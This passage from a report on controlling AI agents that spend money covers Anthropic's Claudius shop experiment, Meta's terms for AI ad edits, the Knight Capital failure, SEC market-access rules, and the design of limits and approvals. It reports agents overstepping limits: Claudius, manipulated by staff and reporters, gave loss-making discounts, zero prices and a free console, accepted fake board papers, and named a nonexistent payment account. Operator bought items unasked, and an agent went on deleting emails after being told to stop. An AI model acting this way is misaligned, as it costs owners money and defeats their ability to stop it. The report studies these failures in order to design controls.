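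Employees found that they could talk Claudius into discounts. It offered 25% off to Anthropic staff, who were about 99% of its customers. A discount of that size can turn a profit into a loss. If a snack costs the shop $3 and sells for $3.60, the shop makes 60 cents, but at 25% off the price is $2.70 and the shop loses 30 cents. When someone pointed out the problem, Claudius announced a plan to end the discounts, then went back to offering them within days. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

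Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. Anthropic also blamed the shop's poor tools and instructions. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment could not separate them. The customers also worked at an AI company, so they were more interested than most shoppers in finding out what an AI shopkeeper would agree to.

In the second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius got better tools, including a record of customers and orders and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. A procedure also required it to research both the price and the delivery date of a new product before quoting either. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but these were more realistic, and weeks in which it sold at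 a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic thought the procedure had helped most, although the models and tools had changed as well.

Anthropic had less success with a second agent, Seymour Cash, which it appointed as chief executive to keep Claudius disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But while Seymour refused more than 100 requests for leniency toward customers, it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop more than discounts because it gave up the whole price. Seymour was much the same kind of model as Claudius and had much the same tendency to please people.

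The agents also showed poor legal judgement. Both supported a contract to buy a large quantity of onions at a price fixed in advance, until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

Anthropic also put a machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, where reporters tried to make it fail. They persuaded Claudius to set its prices to zero and to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", which it then gave away. After the company added Seymour, the reporters produced fake board documents to take away its authority, and the agents accepted them. The shop ended more than $1,000 in debt. Most shops would face a milder test, but this one gives a fairer picture of what happens once people know an agent can be persuaded to give up money.

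### Who answers for an AI's changes

Meta planned to make advertisers solely responsible for its AI's changes to their ads from 30 October 2026, even when Meta itself had switched on the feature, but the plan did not take effect. Meta first postponed the new terms to 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *Meta delays its AI terms to November 20*). On 2 November, *Meta delays commercial terms update indefinitely* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Meta had delayed the terms again, with no new date, and that regulators were asking for details. *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026) confirmed the pause eight days later.

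Meta does not seem to have changed its position on liability. Publishers had complained to EU and UK competition authorities that the terms let Meta use their content without limit for its AI services, a reading Meta rejected. That dispute was about content rights, so the clause on AI edits could return in the same form.

Advertisers already carry much of this risk. Rijo quotes earlier wording, first reported by the trade magazine Adweek, that made them responsible for the output of Meta's AI tools if they chose to use them. The draft dropped that condition. An account update had opted the online bookseller Bookshop.org into an AI feature, which then added an illustration to an ad that people had designed. Under the earlier wording, the company could at least argue that it had never chosen the feature. The advertising agency Exverus pulled live ads to remove such changes, which it said had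 sometimes appeared in campaigns where nobody had enabled the features.

Even a careful advertiser can have trouble opting out of promotions. Bram Van der Hallen, the marketing adviser who discovered Meta's unapproved discounts, found that turning promotions off in an ad did not keep them out of a copy of that ad. The advertiser also had to turn off a separate setting in a different part of Meta's software.

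Meta's current terms cap its liability to an advertiser at $100 or the fees the advertiser paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. Suppose a shop pays Meta $20,000 a year and loses $60,000 honouring a discount it never approved. Under that cap, it could recover at most a third of its loss, even if it proved Meta was at fault. Advertisers must also cover claims that other people bring against Meta over their ads.

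When Meta gives notice of new terms, it treats continued use as acceptance. An advertiser whose agent keeps the campaigns running could therefore accept terms that no person has read.

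## Which controls carry over to agents with real budgets

Fairly simple controls would have reduced most of the losses from automated bidding. The table pairs the main failures with these controls and lists who would have to run each control.

| Failure | Control that would have limited it | Who must operate it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's changing rules for the daily budget | A limit with a stated period and tolerance, which keeps its meaning until the customer agrees to a change | The advertiser, using a tool the platform does not own |
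| DoorDash's overspending on late data | Money set aside before each purchase | Whoever runs the buying software |
| The Google trainee's blank ad | A practice account and a maximum price per purchase | The company that runs the buying tool |
| The failure of Meta's cost caps | A total limit close to normal spending, plus an hourly limit | The advertiser, using software separate from the bidder |
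| Ads at eBay and Uber that added few or no sales | Holdout tests | The advertiser, using its own sales records |
| Google's unannounced increases in search ad prices | Notice of changes to the auction rules | The platform, under a court order or regulation |
| Shared agencies and software that may weaken competition | Tests of losing bids for signs of coordination | The exchange or a competition authority |
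| The unexplained 15% in ISBA's first audit | Purchase records that match on both sides | An independent auditor working for the buyer |
| The eggs that OpenAI's Operator bought without asking | An approval step that the agent cannot skip | The shop or payment company |
| Claudius's loss-making discounts | A minimum price for each item | The shop's checkout software |

The last column does not list the agent. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a proposal for limiting the resources agents use, distinguishes between telling an agent how much it has left and having an outside monitor halt it at its limit. Telling the agent helps it plan, but only the monitor enforces a hard limit, because it works whatever the agent decides.

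### The most an agent can lose

If everything a failing agent buys turns out to be worthless, its owner can lose at most

maximum loss = min(L, r × t) + C.

The loss is min(L, r × t) + C, where L is the hard limit on spending, r is the fastest rate at which the agent can spend, t is the time until someone notices the problem and stops it, and C is whatever the agent has already committed to pay later.

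Suppose an agent normally spends $200 a day and has a hard limit of $5,000 a day, and someone checks its spending every eight hours. Without a limit on its speed, it could spend the whole $5,000 within minutes of a check. Adding a hard limit of $50 an hour reduces the most it can spend between checks to 8 × $50, or $400. That limit is still six times the agent's average hourly spending, so it should not often block normal purchases unless the agent does most of its buying at once.

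Faster checks alone could hardly achieve the same result. If the agent can spend $500 a minute, someone would have to stop it within 48 seconds to keep the loss to $400. The hourly limit also prevents the agent from spending $5,000 just before midnight and another $5,000 just after, when the daily limit resets.

Neither limit covers commitments if it counts only payments. Suppose the agent signs a 12-month software contract at $40 a month. It pays $40 today and owes another $440. If it signed one such contract every hour, it would pay $320 between checks, well within its limit, and leave its owner owing another $3,520. A better limit would count the full $480 when the agent signs.

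### Reserving money before a purchase

A limit can also fail when several purchases draw on the same balance. Suppose $100 is left and two copies of an agent each want to spend $80. If both check the balance before either buys, both see $100 and together they spend $160.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 reports of agents overrunning their budgets, mostly through their own use of language models. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. Khan searched for failures, so the collection cannot show how common they are. In an experiment, agents that shared a budget without coordinating their checks exceeded it in all 30 runs. When the software let only one agent at a time check and update the total, the agents did not exceed the budget in any of the 30 runs.

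With reservation, the payment system subtracts a purchase's maximum possible price from the available budget before the purchase goes ahead. The first agent's request sets aside $80, leaving only $20 for the second agent. Once the purchase is complete, the system charges the actual price and returns any remainder. *Agent libOS* (2026) applies this method to agents' use of computing resources. If an action is known never to have started, the system releases the reservation. If that is unclear and no better measurement is available, it counts the maximum as used.

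Reservation ties up money. Khan's default method reserved four to six times what the agents' requests eventually cost. At five times the cost, an agent with $100 could have only two $10 purchases in progress, because each would tie up $50. But a shopping agent usually knows the price in advance and can reserve about that much.

When one agent hands work to another, it should also hand over part of its own allowance. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that does this, so that two agents cannot spend the same money. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $100 could give another agent −$50 and end up with $150. It also ignored a dollar budget that had run out. The developers fixed both bugs in the next version, but the bugs show that the code behind a hard limit needs testing too.

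Businesses can already buy hard limits. The payments company Stripe issues cards with limits per purchase and per period. New cards without other limits default to $500 a day. But Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* warns that its running totals can be up to 30 seconds late, and that tips and fees added afterwards can push spending over a limit. In 30 seconds, an agent making a $20 purchase every second could spend another $600.

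The hourly limit in the example would need extra work. HexDocs' *Stripe.Resources.Issuing.Card.SpendingControls.SpendingLimits*, a programmers' reference, lists daily, weekly, monthly and yearly limits but no hourly one. The owner would have to run a server that approves or declines each purchase. The server would have two seconds to answer, according to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*.

### Price checks, practice accounts and stopping

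A limit on each purchase does not replace a limit on the total. An agent limited to $100 per purchase can still spend $4,950 by making fifty purchases of $99. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (2026) warns that a series of valid payments can exceed the intended budget.

Limits on cost also miss some pricing mistakes. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock trading, gives the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders cost $4,000, so a cost limit would not catch the mistake. To catch it, the software has to compare the price per share with the market price. Agents can make similar mistakes. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) notes that an agent may reason correctly about a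 trade and then get the units wrong in the payment instruction.

A practice account should contain no real money and no password or key that works on the real account. Otherwise, keeping the two accounts separate depends on the agent or its operator choosing the right one.

When an owner stops an agent, the payment system should refuse new purchases and cancel pending orders. If it only refuses new purchases, ten pending orders of $300 each can still cost the owner $3,000. The stop must work without the agent's cooperation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how an agent began deleting a safety researcher's emails and continued after she told it to stop.

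### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Runaway software was a problem on a much larger scale in stock trading, where regulators had already made many of these controls compulsory. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of US trading in listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software error.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces Knight's loss to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician had installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A later change had disabled the part of that old code that counted how much of an order had already been filled. The new orders triggered the old code, which made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212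 customer orders.

Knight had limits, but none of them could stop the program. The unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit, while Knight's positions reached about $6.65 billion. Nothing connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. Knight's main monitoring tool relied on people to watch it, did not show them the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Some of Knight's trading groups also had position limits, but these did not count orders that had not yet gone through.

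Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to repair the program while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused the same error on those servers. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the program from the market. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute while the program ran.

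Knight had missed an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened. The firm corrected that system but did not ask whether others could also send mistaken orders. Test data, like test orders, has to stay out of live systems.

### The market access rule

The SEC adopted rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that trade directly on exchanges or give customers access to them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires these brokers to have controls designed to reject orders that would exceed a pre-set limit for each customer or for the broker itself, orders with unreasonable prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates. A check for duplicates would also suit shopping agents, since an agent may order twice if the first confirmation does not arrive.

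The SEC decided that limits should count orders when a broker sends them, much as a reservation does, because losses can build up before a later check would detect them. Many orders never lead to a trade, so brokers may count orders at less than their full value if they keep checking their estimates of how many will.

The SEC also explained how a broker can enforce one limit in several markets without a shared running total. The broker can divide a customer's $1 million limit into $200,000 at each of five exchanges, but it cannot raise the limit at one exchange even if the customer has spent little at the others. An owner whose agent buys on five platforms could divide the agent's budget the same way, although some of the money might go unused.

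The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial limits. The SEC explained that a customer that controlled them would be "policing itself". The broker may use another company's software if that company is independent of the customer. SEC staff say in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a broker should be ready to show why it chose a particular limit and how the limit meaningfully reduces possible losses. A limit of 20 times normal spending would need a good explanation.

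Each year the broker must review its controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, without noticing the drafting error. The review itself had a more serious weakness, which was that staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked but never considered what would happen if the program that sent the orders malfunctioned.

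In its first case under the rule, the SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of the firm's loss (SEC, 2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the settlement required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The rule had not prevented the loss, but it gave the SEC a standard for judging those controls.

### What advertising lacks

Advertising has no equivalent rule. Advertisers can set limits, but no one has to check that those limits are reasonable, block absurd prices or certify each year that the controls work.

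It would also be hard to decide who should take the broker's role. A broker bears the immediate financial risk of its customers' orders, so it has its own reason to block a bad one. Google and Meta receive more money when an advertiser overspends. An independent demand-side platform is closer to a broker, but it may charge a percentage of spending, in which case it also earns more from overspending. A card company can refuse a payment, but the advertiser may still owe the platform for ads that have already run.

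Industry standards for agents have begun to fill part of this gap. AdCP, the protocol for deals between buyers' and sellers' agents, now includes checks by a separate governance agent. The buyer's agent can request a check before sending an order, and the seller can request another before carrying it out. These checks could catch an order for more than the client authorised. However, the protocol commits the budget only when someone reports the outcome, which happens after approval. Two sellers could therefore both get approval to spend the same money, unless the governance agent keeps its own count of pending orders.

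### Where general agents differ from bidders

An automated bidder makes thousands of similar purchases for a few cents each, and the platform can often refund mistakes. A general agent might make five purchases in a day, each costing between $20 and $2,000, from sellers with different refund rules. It can also sign contracts, and it may follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page or email. These differences affect some controls more than others.

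| Control | Does it still work? | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total hard limit | Yes | It must count a contract's full value when the agent signs |
| Hourly limit | Partly | One legitimate purchase may exceed it, so large purchases need another route |
| Reserving money | Yes | Open-ended contracts need a stated maximum |
| Price limit per purchase | Partly | Unusual items have no market price for comparison |
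| Practice account | Partly | Good behaviour in practice is weaker evidence, because the agent will meet new situations |
| Stop that cancels pending orders | Partly | Some purchases and contracts are final |
| Holdout tests | Rarely | A few varied purchases provide too little data |
| Matching purchase records | Yes | The records must include what the customer asked for |
| Notice of rule changes | Yes | It should also cover changes to the agent's model and tools |
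| Tests for coordination | Partly | Agents from different suppliers may use the same model |
| Approval by a person | Better than for bidders | A person has time to read five requests a day |

Manipulation makes the worst case more likely. A faulty agent may stop well short of its limit by chance, but a fraudster who knows the limits will aim just below them. If an agent can spend $100 at a time and $400 a day without approval, the fraudster can ask for $99 four times. Owners should therefore set limits assuming that someone will take the full amount. They can also restrict whom the agent may pay. Stripe lets a business block categories of shops, although a fraudulent seller may belong to a permitted category.

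A spending limit does not stop an unauthorized purchase that falls below it. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines an agent that buys a shirt for less than $30 after its user told it only to find one. The shop, the agent's provider and the payment service could all have accurate records, yet none would link the charge to the user's instruction. Luitel proposes a signed record of what the user allowed, with a reference number that follows the task from company to company. In this example, the shop would check the record at checkout and refuse the purchase.

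Google's AP2 protocol provides part of this system, though it does not specify who bears the loss in a dispute. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would require certain agents to keep real-time records of their actions. According to Luitel, the bill would not expressly require records that connect the different companies.

An agent should need separate permission to sign contracts. Brinsa recommends giving an ad agent only the access each job needs, so an agent monitoring campaigns can only read data, and one preparing campaigns cannot activate them. By the same reasoning, an agent that compares suppliers does not need authority to sign a contract with one of them.

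### The cost of tight limits

Tight limits block good purchases as well as bad ones. The $50 hourly limit reduces the worst loss between checks by $4,600. Suppose it also blocks four good purchases a year, costing $150 each in lost profit, or $600 a year. The limit then pays for itself if the agent would otherwise lose the full $5,000 at least once every seven or eight years. Few owners can estimate well how likely such a loss is. A firm that could not survive one may sensibly accept the cost of the limit even if the loss is less likely than that.

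Warnings can reduce missed purchases. The SEC suggests that brokers set up alerts for when a customer approaches a limit, and an agent's owner could use a similar alert to decide whether to raise the agent's limit. The agent could also send larger purchases to a person for approval, but people may stop reading the requests.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files and found that flaws in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often because it would otherwise have asked for approval hundreds of times in a session. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the action would do. Some cases involved both.

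*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe. Suppose one of an agent's 300 purchases is fraudulent. If a system sends a reviewer only the five most suspicious purchases, there is an 80% chance that the fraudulent one is among them, so an alert reviewer who catches 95% of the fraud they see would catch it 76% of the time overall. If the system sends all 300, the reviewer tires and catches it only 40% of the time. These percentages are invented, and the comparison depends on how quickly the reviewer's attention declines and how well the system picks out suspicious purchases. If the five included the fraudulent purchase only 40% of the time, the reviewer would catch it 38% of the time, slightly less often than when reviewing all 300.

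People also approve unwanted actions when there are few requests. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed each action for approval, another left the decisions to a model, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

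The group with standing rules did worst, with about 60% of the unwanted actions going through, compared with about 46% when a model decided and 40% when people approved each action. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. No real money was at stake, so people may have been less careful than usual. Even so, the result supports numerical limits, which can refuse a purchase without asking anyone.

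*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that requests for approval should show whether the user could undo the action. A request might say that a hotel booking is refundable until Friday, or that a deposit is not refundable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention. It also recommends choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approval. Under that rule, an agency employee whose bonus depends on ad spending should not approve an increase in a client's budget.

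*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. This could be a sensible way to supervise work that people can watch and undo. It is less suitable for payments, since interrupting after a payment may be too late.

A reasonable design for the agent that normally spends $200 a day would let it buy from approved sellers without asking, up to $50 an hour. A person would approve each larger purchase and every contract, after seeing the full cost and the cancellation terms. The payment system would reserve the money first and refuse anything that took the day's total above $1,000, even if the person had approved it. If the approver received more than a few requests a day, the owner should raise the $50 limit or give the agent less to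 do.
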